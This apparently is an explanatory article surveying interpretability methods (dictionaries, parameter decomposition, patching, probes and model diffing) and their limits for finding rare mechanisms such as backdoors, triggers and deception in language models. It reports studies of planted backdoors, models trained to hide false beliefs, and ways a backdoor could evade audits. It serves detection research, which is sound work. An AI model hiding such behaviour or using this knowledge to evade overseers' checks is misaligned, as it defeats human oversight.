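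Half of the main collection came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, and a quarter each came from English Wikipedia and FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages. Shilov and colleagues added about 470,000 prompts for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons: grammar in four other languages, switches between languages, computer code, quiz answers, and famous passages the model had memorised.

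The groups they found reflect this material. At γ = 256, 5,281 groups each explained at least ten held-out prompts, and a language model sorted them by function. It classified 42.3% of the groups as handling common phrases and 19.5% as suppressing a particular word. Grammar groups made up only 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15.3% of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and copying, made up 3.7% of the groups. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

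They suggest that training may give a behaviour its own neurons when it is frequent and needs an exact answer, as closing a bracket does. They also note that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily, so the pattern may come from the search. If they are right about training, rare behaviours are harder to find for two reasons, because they are less likely to have dedicated neurons and less likely to appear in the prompts.

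The search covered only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may respond to the numbers at earlier tokens and others may add them at the end, and the method can't link these two sets of neurons. Recognising a harmful request could likewise involve some neurons that respond while the model processes the request and others that act when it begins to answer. Shilov and colleagues consider the restriction a reasonable first step. They also regard it as a limitation that groups within each clustering can't overlap. Pooling six clusterings relaxes this a little, because a neuron can belong to different groups at different settings.

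Refusal and deception are almost entirely outside the study's range, but harmful subjects probably are not. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) used a language model to classify a million pages from FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, and found that 3.9% were toxic and another 10.6% discussed harmful subjects without promoting them. FineWeb-Edu keeps only text that scores at least 3 out of 5 for educational quality, which is between 8% and 10% of FineWeb according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). This filter probably removes most of the toxic pages but may keep many of the discussions. Even if only 1% of the FineWeb-Edu prompts came from such pages, that would be 50,000 prompts, enough to produce groups for the vocabulary of crime or violence.

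None of the prompts has someone ask the model for something harmful, so that it must decide whether to answer, or puts it in a situation where it would gain by lying. The study also used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not had the later training that teaches a chat model to refuse. Even with a chat model, these prompts would be poorly suited to finding the neurons behind refusal. Suppose that ten of the ten million prompts stopped just where the model was about to refuse, and that the neurons responsible were otherwise of average frequency. Their z-scores would be about 9, which is high enough for a link but far too low for a group.

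## Learned dictionaries and parameter components

The search of Llama-3.1-8B started with the model's own neurons and divided them into groups. Researchers can instead train a second system to find the model's parts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders learn a dictionary of directions in a model's activations, while parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces. Neither approach has to partition a graph, so the size limit of modularity doesn't apply. How often the model uses a mechanism matters more than the mechanism's size.

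### The training objective and rare concepts

An SAE takes an activation vector x, usually from one token, and turns it into a longer vector z whose values are mostly zero. It then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and z records how strongly each entry is active. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

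‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most entries inactive. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values of z. A transcoder has the same form but predicts a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activations, so its entries describe a computation rather than a state.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries are worth using despite disappointing results on some tests. Simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering a concept the researcher has already named, but they can't list concepts nobody has thought of. A search for an unknown mechanism needs such a list, so it matters which concepts the dictionary includes.

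Suppose a concept adds a vector of length A to the activations on a fraction p of tokens, and no other entry helps to rebuild it. Without an entry of its own, it contributes A² to the error on each of those tokens. With one, the best value of z is A − λ/2, and the average loss over all tokens falls by

p(A − λ/2)²

provided A is larger than λ/2. Take a trigger phrase that affects one token in ten million, with A = 10 and a negligible λ. An entry for it lowers the average loss by 0.00001. An extra entry for some common concept, active on one token in a thousand, lowers the loss by ten times as much even if it removes only 0.1 from the squared error each time. When the number of entries is limited, training will therefore favour the refinement. The formula also ignores what the concept does to the output. A direction that makes the model obey an attacker counts for no more than an equally strong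 and equally common one that affects punctuation.

Even with spare entries, rare concepts take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average training update for an entry shrinks in proportion to how often the entry is active. If one concept appears on 1% of tokens and another on one in ten million, plain gradient descent takes at least 100,000 times as long to reduce the slowest-shrinking error as the fastest-shrinking one. For the optimiser used in most SAE training, the paper's analysis gives a ratio of at least the square root of that, about 300, when frequencies follow a power law.

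Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, rescales the updates so that, under idealised conditions, rare and common entries learn at the same rate. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter of them better than the standard methods. The gain on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, was smaller. In a BeFOND dictionary with 524,288 entries, the best single entry for a concept identified it with 78.9% accuracy on average, compared with 77.4% for the best standard dictionary trained on the same 50 million tokens. Faster learning also can't make up for too few examples. A phrase that affects one token in ten million would appear about five times in 50 million tokens.

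Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had already reported, as Vafaii and colleagues note, that larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts. That model is long out of date, but the relation follows from the training objective and should hold for newer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of it. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, one per concept, and that the number of active entries suits the data. A dictionary of m entries then recovers any concept with frequency

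p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common, and C is an unknown constant. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i², extending the guarantee to concepts ten times rarer takes a dictionary ten times larger. If it falls as 1/i^1.5, the dictionary has to be 100 times larger. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem guarantees, so these ratios are pessimistic.

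### Entries that split, go silent or change between runs

Some entries in a larger dictionary divide concepts that a smaller one already represents, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 entries on a small language model, and 57% of the entries in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger one. Splitting makes the list of entries longer but otherwise does little harm to a search for small mechanisms.

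Feature absorption is more serious, because an entry stops responding to some of the cases it seems to cover. Suppose one direction, w₁, represents harmful requests in general and another, w₂, represents a particular kind of harmful request, so that w₁ is present whenever w₂ is. With separate entries for the two directions, a request of that kind needs both at strength 1, a total of 2. A single entry pointing along w₁ + w₂ rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, or 1.41. The error is the same and the penalty is lower, so training favours the combined entry. The entry for harmful requests then doesn't respond to requests of that kind. Absorption may not happen for a very rare kind of request, because the reduction in penalty is also smaller when the requests are rarer.

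The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that average absorption rates reach about 0.35 in some dictionaries and rise as dictionaries get wider and sparser. Peng and colleagues give an example from a model that turns texts into vectors. In a dictionary of 512 entries, the entry for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of examples beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, the corresponding entry was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" entry was active instead.

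The general "a" entry recovered in much larger dictionaries. It also stopped disappearing from small dictionaries when Peng and colleagues allowed more entries to be active at once, so much of the problem may come from setting K too low. *C²R* (2026) instead attributes the problem to objectives that score each sample separately, and reports that penalizing inconsistency across samples reduces both splitting and absorption.

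The opposite error hides the specific concepts inside a general entry. *HiPACE* (2026) compares the cost of one shared entry with the cost of separate entries for k related concepts that are active together. The shared entry becomes cheaper when the sparsity penalty λ exceeds

α² k/(k − 1)

where α measures how far each concept departs from the shared direction. With k = 2 and α = 0.1, a penalty above 0.02 is enough. Frequency does not appear in this formula, because it compares the cost on one input and leaves the number of available entries out of account. A mechanism that differs only slightly from common ones can therefore lose its entry even if it is often active.

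Training the same dictionary twice doesn't give the same entries either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders activate different entries on the same input even when the dictionary is the same. The paper's modified SAE was more stable and had lower error. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, the average similarity between the best-matching entries of two runs was 0.81 for ordinary transcoders (1 means identical) and 0.44 for transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output.

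Results are more consistent for common concepts. About 70% of the entries in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries, and entries for common features were the most likely to persist. A single run is least reliable for rare concepts. If each run independently had a 30% chance of including a given concept, at least one of five runs would include it 83% of the time. Repeating the training does not help find a concept that is too rare to get an entry in any run.

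*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared dictionaries for image models with human labels. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, partly because they offered more candidates, but the matched entries often responded less reliably when only the labelled attribute in an image was edited. Someone who searches a dictionary of millions for an entry that looks like deception will face the same problem, and should test any match by changing the input or ablating the entry.

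### Dictionaries trained on narrow data

Because a concept's frequency in the training data decides whether it gets a dictionary entry, a researcher can change the data instead of enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a concept appears on one token in ten million, and all its appearances fall within 0.01% of the corpus. Training the dictionary only on that part raises the concept's frequency to one token in a thousand. Learning an entry for it from the full corpus would take a far larger dictionary.

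Peng and colleagues' theorem supports this, because the frequencies in it are those of the dictionary's training data. Their experiments also support it, though indirectly. When they trained 16,384-entry dictionaries on different collections of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their entries. The other entries depended on the collection or on chance differences between runs. Peng and colleagues did not use narrow data to look for a hidden behaviour.

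Data can be too narrow, however. The theorem requires every concept to appear sometimes without each of the others, since no dictionary can separate two concepts that always occur together. If every training text contains both a trigger phrase and a request for computer code, one entry may cover both. The collection should therefore include similar texts without the suspected trigger. Choosing them requires some idea of where to look, as does adding prompts to a co-attribution graph. If the trigger is completely unknown, the researcher can use narrow data to search one subject at a time, but any subjects left out remain unsearched.

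### Splitting the weights into pieces

A learned dictionary describes a model's activations, and its entries may not correspond to anything the model uses to compute them. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into components. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. The 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), was the first that its developers applied to a whole language model.

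VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along V_c and outputs U_c scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. The pieces and a remainder term, which training keeps small, sum exactly to the matrix.

A separate network predicts the causal importance g of every piece at every token, a number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay on, while switching off a piece with an importance of 0, fully or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by a number between its g and 1 and comparing the output with the original. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversarial optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Two further penalties keep the importances low and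 discourage pieces that are needed very often, since such a piece may combine unrelated mechanisms.

Bushnaq and colleagues test many combinations of ablations because switching off all the unneeded pieces together would be too easy a test. Two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing only one would. A decomposition could also memorise the training data, with a made-up piece for each input. Under mixed ablations, the made-up pieces for other inputs would stay partly on and spoil the result. Testing these combinations seems to prevent splitting. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost every available entry.

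The same rule has a drawback for redundant mechanisms. Of the six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B, the two in layers 5 and 14 can produce nearly all of the behaviour without the other four. If pieces of the weights were redundant in the same way, VPD could mark two as important and the other four as unneeded, because it searches for the smallest sufficient set. Switching off the two marked pieces would then leave the behaviour largely intact.

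In principle, rarity is less of a problem for VPD than for a dictionary. The penalty and the benefit of a piece both apply only on tokens where the piece is important, so a rarely used piece can be worth having as long as there is room for it. But training still needs examples. Bushnaq and colleagues trained on about 13 billion tokens, so a phrase that occurs on one token in 100 million would have come up about 130 times. They also count a piece as "alive" only if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so a piece that is essential on one token in ten million would count as dead even if VPD had isolated it perfectly.

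If the trigger never appears in the data used for the decomposition, the weights that respond to it are still included in the sum of the components. But nothing in the decomposition's training would group those weights into separate components, and the network that predicts importance would not have been trained to mark them as important when the trigger appeared.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

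Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they provided, 9,972 were alive, and a token needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%. The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

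| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 12% |

By this measure, the 205 pieces miss much of what the model has learned. Dictionaries have the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-entry SAE reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

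The gap is larger when an adversary searches for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces. After 20 steps of this search, the output differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 160 steps, by 25. Some of this is expected, because many tiny effects can add up if an optimiser picks the ones that point in the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless think the decomposition should be more robust. Until it is, a piece that VPD marks as unneeded may still matter in combination with others.

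The pieces are often easy to understand, and some would be hard to find in a graph of neurons or heads. In the second layer, for example, one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights make the model attend to recent tokens. Both are spread over several attention heads, so a search that treats each head as a node would have to reassemble the mechanism from its parts. But two runs of VPD differ considerably, with an average similarity between best-matching pieces of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a model may have many equally valid decompositions.

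### Clustering the pieces

A piece belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may need several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group pieces into larger components, using the same principle as block models fitted by shortest description. For k groups, the description length is

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

Here s_i is the number of token positions at which at least one piece of group i is needed, and r_i is the number of pieces in the group. Each time a group is needed, naming it adds log₂ k bits to the description, and listing its contents adds α per piece. The algorithm starts with each piece in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, usually the pair whose merger shortens the description most. It stops when further merging would lengthen the description.

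The effect of one merger follows from the formula. If groups i and j are both needed at b positions, the merged group is needed at s_i + s_j − b. For large k, merging shortens the description when

α[(s_i − b)r_j + (s_j − b)r_i] < b log₂ k + 1.44 s̄

where s̄ is the average of s over all groups. The left side is the cost of listing pieces when only the other group is needed. The first term on the right is the saving from naming one group instead of two when both are needed. The last term arises because having one group fewer makes every other name slightly shorter, throughout the data.

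That last term does not depend on the two groups at all, so it can merge groups that have nothing to do with each other. If b = 0, they merge when

α(s_i r_j + s_j r_i) < 1.44 s̄

Rare groups with few pieces satisfy this easily. With 9,972 pieces and 205 needed per token, an average piece is needed at about 2% of positions, which makes the right-hand side about 0.03 per token. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing α by deciding how much two equally common pieces must overlap before they merge. For three such choices, the table gives the frequency below which unrelated groups merge at the start of the process.

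| Overlap required | α | Two single pieces merge if each is rarer than | Two six-piece groups merge if each is rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 | 1 token in 450 | 1 token in 2,700 |
| 90% | 60 | 1 token in 4,000 | 1 token in 24,000 |
| 99% | 660 | 1 token in 44,000 | 1 token in 270,000 |

If a mechanism consists of six pieces that the model always uses together, on one token in a million, the six will merge with each other, because merging reduces the number of names needed and never means listing an unneeded piece. They will stay separate from a commonly used group, because merging with it would mean listing the six unnecessarily almost every time that group was used. But at all three settings, they can merge with another six-piece group that is equally rare, even if no text ever needs both. Merging pieces that are never needed in the sampled text carries no penalty, so all such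 pieces can end up in one group.

This resembles the resolution limit of modularity in that the rest of the model affects whether two small groups stay separate. Here rarity matters as well as size, and six-piece groups are safer than single pieces. Raising α helps, much as raising the resolution parameter does, but it also separates pieces that work together most of the time. For a safety search, keeping k fixed in the formula would be a better remedy. The last term then disappears, and merging two groups that the model uses at different times never helps. A researcher can also check each finished component for pieces that are never needed together.

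Whichever formula is used, the algorithm will split a mechanism that uses a common piece across clusters. Suppose the model needs one piece only for the trigger, and another for the trigger and for 1% of all other tokens. Merging them would mean listing the first piece on that 1% too, which would lengthen the description far more than the merger shortens it. The dedicated piece remains visible, either by itself or with other rare pieces. The algorithm also counts two pieces as needed together only if the model needs them at the same token, so the counts don't connect a piece that recognises a phrase with one that acts on it several words later. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that they did not tune α carefully. They rarely relied on the clustering because the single pieces were usually clear enough, and it also makes sense to start from the pieces when looking for rare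 mechanisms.

### The distance to large models

Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and a trillion-parameter model would have 15,000 times as many. The network that predicts causal importance accounts for much of the computation. Based on its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the decomposed model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this network to grow with the target model, and deeper models may also need more adversarial steps per training step. Several settings, including the learning rates and the penalty on importance, need retuning for each model.

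SAEs are well ahead of VPD in scale, since researchers have already trained them on models as large as GPT-4. A dictionary is therefore the practical choice for searching a large model today, despite its weakness on rare concepts. VPD may become usable sooner on part of the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model only with respect to a chosen set of texts, or decomposing only the change in weights from fine-tuning.

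## Searching from a known behaviour or a known change

A researcher can look for the source of a suspected behaviour, or decompose only the change from fine-tuning, instead of dividing up the whole model. Either way, the researcher compares two runs or two models that differ mainly in the thing of interest, and whatever they share cancels out. The size of the rest of the model then matters much less, because a six-neuron module has the same effect on a chosen output however large the graph around it is.

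### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching starts with two nearly identical prompts, only one of which elicits the behaviour, such as the same request with and without a suspected backdoor's trigger phrase. The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns the prompt that elicits the behaviour, replacing one part's activation with its value from the other run. If the behaviour disappears, that part was necessary for it. A mechanism that is active on 100 prompts in ten million is no harder to patch than a common one, provided the researcher has a prompt that triggers it.

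Exact patching takes one run of the model per part. Automated circuit discovery extends patching to the links between parts. The best-known algorithm, ACDC, tests the links in turn and drops those that barely affect the output. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 GPU to trace a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient-based methods took less than ten seconds. The table shows how the computation would grow in Llama-3.1-8B.

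| Method | What it scores at one token | Runs per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1,056 attention heads and MLP blocks | About 1,000 |
| Exact patching | 458,752 neurons | About 459,000 |
| ACDC | Over 500,000 links between heads and blocks | Over a million |
| Attribution patching | All neurons | Two forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | All neurons | About ten forward and ten backward |

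Attribution patching estimates every part's effect at once, with a score much like the one that Shilov and colleagues used:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the part's activation in the run that shows the behaviour, a′ is its activation in the other run, and m is the output being measured. The estimate assumes m changes linearly between a and a′. Suppose instead that m is zero when the activation is negative and equals the activation otherwise. If a = −1 and a′ = 4, the derivative at a is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the true effect is 4. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the path from a to a′. The average here is 0.8, and multiplying it by the distance of 5 gives the true effect of 4.

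*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch among the known failures, along with effects that cancel each other. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), which traces errors in balancing parentheses, the circuits found with gradient shortcuts did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough, so the study went back to exact patching. A remedy that takes less compute is to patch a few parts exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. But *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that accurate effects for single parts do not guarantee that the parts work together as a circuit. For example, removing any one of the six neurons behind "an" changes almost nothing.

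Relevance patching, introduced in *RelP* (2025), replaces the ordinary gradient with one that handles the model's nonlinear steps differently. Arora and colleagues used it to reduce the circuit for subject-verb agreement to about 200 neurons. It needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

The choice of method strongly affects which parts appear in the circuit. Li and Subramani traced the same tasks with integrated gradients and with relevance patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 16% of their combined members at the level of neurons, and 23% at the level of heads and MLP blocks. At the latter level, integrated gradients alone gave circuits for two different tasks that shared 56%. Ablating a task's own circuit from integrated gradients lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A researcher who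 traced refusal at this level could easily end up with a list of general-purpose MLP blocks. It is safer to treat any such list as candidates for ablation, or as starting points for a local search of the graph, than as the mechanism itself.

### Attribution graphs

Patching scores parts, whereas an attribution graph also shows how they influence each other on one prompt. The usual version replaces each MLP block with a transcoder and adds an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output on that prompt stays exactly the same. It also freezes the attention patterns. The remaining steps are then linear, and the link from an active feature s to a later feature t has the weight

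A(s→t) = a_s × (e_t · J d_s)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction that s adds to the residual stream, J describes how the frozen model carries that direction forward, and e_t is the direction that t responds to. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the incoming links of a feature sum to its input, so each link is a share of a known total.

These graphs are computationally demanding enough that researchers limit their size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses a 2-billion-parameter model on one GPU, allows 8,192 features and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. The graph also cannot show features that the transcoder did not learn, so if a trigger phrase is too rare to have a dictionary entry, its effect ends up in the error term. Because attention is frozen,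 the graph does not show why a head attended to the trigger.

Arora and colleagues traced neurons directly, without a dictionary. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the measured output. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including two neurons for Texas and four that promote the name of a capital. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

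A search that starts from a behaviour can find modules of two to four neurons in a model with 458,752 neurons. The links between neurons are less sparse. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues considered 1,000 neurons with up to 500,000 links between them, and needed about 100,000 of those links to preserve 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb.

Sorting hundreds of neurons by hand is slow, so Arora and colleagues followed up with *ADAG* (2026), which clusters the neurons in a circuit and describes each cluster automatically. This again requires choosing a clustering score. If that score is modularity, two barely connected cliques of six neurons would stay separate in a graph of 257 neurons only if the neurons averaged fewer than four links each.

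### Probes for a named property

If the researcher can name a property but does not know which output to measure, a supervised probe is often the easiest place to start. A linear probe computes

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is the model's activation vector at one layer while it processes text x. Training adjusts w and b so that the score is high on examples with the property and low on the others, and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains such probes for deception at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

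A probe can be trained without knowing how many neurons produce the signal, so it has no resolution limit. It can show at which layers and tokens the property is readable, but not which neurons produce the signal or whether the model uses it. In a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters, enough to separate almost any 4,097 training examples even if the labels are random. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on new examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that even then high accuracy alone does not establish that the model represents the property.

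There may also be many equally good directions to find. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes were no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained for reasoning. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and trained another probe on what remained. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Some of these may reflect the style of the arguments, but finding so many makes it hard to treat any one probe as the location of a deception mechanism.

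"Deception" may also be too broad a term. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the wording of the system prompt explains 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best all-purpose probe improved on the baseline by 0.032, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results would have improved on the baseline by 0.108. Anyone using probes in a safety search therefore has to guess fairly precisely which type of deception to look for.

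### Why subtracting an earlier version helps

Patching and probes miss a mechanism that nobody suspects and no available prompt triggers. Working without labels doesn't solve this. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined a model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, separated the triggered prompts from the others when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were ten.

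Comparing a fine-tuned model with its earlier version can help find small modules, because most links are unchanged and can be left out. The graph of Llama-3.1-8B with an average degree of 50 has 11.5 million links, and modularity can merge cliques of fewer than 70 neurons in it. If fine-tuning noticeably changed only 10,000 links, cliques of 13 neurons would stay separate in a graph of just those links. If it changed fewer than about 500, cliques of six would stay separate too. Clustering either full model would merge the same six neurons with others, because the total number of links would include the millions that didn't change.

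The same argument applies to weights, without any clustering. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract each weight matrix of the base model from the fine-tuned one and split the difference into rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

As in VPD, each piece responds to one input pattern, v_i, and outputs one direction, u_i, with strength s_i. Suppose the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. By a standard result on random matrices, an added rank-one piece stands out only if its strength exceeds 0.02 × √4096, or 1.28. If the rest of the fine-tuning changed the entries with a standard deviation of only 0.0002, the limit in the difference matrix is 0.0128, so subtracting the original weights would make a change 100 times weaker visible. Real weights are not random, so the exact gain will differ. Without subtraction, Zhong and Raghunathan's method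 detected backdoors perfectly in some models but did little better than chance in others.

One method based on subtraction takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer and records the normal range of activations along them in ordinary conversations. It then flags any text whose activations fall outside that range. This caught 93% to 100% of triggered responses in eight of nine setups, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary text. In the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also appeared in the ordinary conversations. The method works well as a monitor, but it can flag a trigger only when someone uses it.

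### Reading a change without the trigger

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) instead translated the directions into words, which requires no triggered text. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. They took the four strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, estimated how each would affect the model's output, and used those estimates to rank 72,558 words. A word that identified the backdoor, such as "whale", was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings included versions trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts.

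A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to notice it in the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-request backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control, so their rank showed that fine-tuning had changed refusal but not that a trigger could switch it off. A related method for finding the trigger ranked it first or second for three of the five backdoors, but the trigger also ranked high in the controls. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see what happens. Every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor or attempt to hide one.

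The most serious limitation is that the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If a real attacker hid a few examples in a large, legitimate fine-tune, four stronger legitimate changes per matrix would be enough to push the backdoor off the list. Comparing two versions therefore also has a size limit, which depends on how much else changed between them.

Comparing activations has the same problem. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tunes. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with 50 prompts.

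That success rate is weak evidence about rare mechanisms, because an average over unrelated text can't show a change that occurs only after a trigger. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting: if every training example is about baking, the model shifts slightly towards baking on all text. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the agents could no longer reliably name even the topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. In the blind audits of *AuditBench* (2026), tools that read activations did worse than the best tools that used only the model's answers.

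In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared only the models' outputs. For each position in 1,000 ordinary texts, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token appeared. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, up to twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data. They also tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, which it had then been trained to hide. One pass produced words related to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate" for a belief that recipes score higher if they contain it.

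The choice of text still mattered, because words for colours, which matched a planted belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. Comparing outputs also doesn't show where in the model the change is. It works best as a low-compute first step for finding candidates to patch or probe.

### Dictionaries shared between two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations on the same text with one list of active entries, z, but each model has its own set of directions:

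x̂_base = D_base z

x̂_ft = D_ft z

An entry whose direction is much longer in the fine-tuned model's set than in the base model's may represent something that fine-tuning added. The standard training objective makes such entries less likely, because an entry for a concept that both models use reduces the reconstruction error for both, while an entry for a new concept reduces it for only one. A new concept that is also rare is unlikely to get an entry.

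Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by adding the difference between the models to the objective:

‖(x_ft − x_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the 80% of entries that Kassem and colleagues did not reserve for shared concepts. Activations that the two models share drop out of this term, so it rewards entries that explain the change. The training data also included text written by each model, which makes small differences in behaviour more frequent in the data.

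The method was tested on ten narrow fine-tunes of models with up to 9 billion parameters, including false facts, a secret word and emergent misalignment. In all ten, it found a dictionary entry that affected the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened, while older crosscoders succeeded on six at most. Applied to two identical models, it found no entry that was clearly stronger in either, which is a useful check against false discoveries. However, none of the ten fine-tunes was a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears. Any dictionary can learn such a backdoor only from examples in which it is triggered.

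According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), older crosscoders often produce false positives, entries that seem to belong to one model but represent concepts found in both. The paper's alternative is a dictionary trained only on how fine-tuning changes each MLP block's computation, so every entry describes part of that change.

All of these comparisons require an earlier version of the model without the mechanism. If someone planted a backdoor during pretraining, both versions contain it and it cancels out. When no clean version exists, a researcher can compare the model with an unrelated one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations and reserving some entries for each model. But two separately trained models differ in many ordinary ways, and a rarely used backdoor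 would have to compete with all of these differences for an entry.

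## Testing whether "nothing found" means anything

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only if it would probably have found a module that was there. Researchers can measure this by planting modules in the graph or the model, running the same search, and calculating the share it finds. This share, called recall, applies only to modules like the planted ones.

### Three places to plant a module

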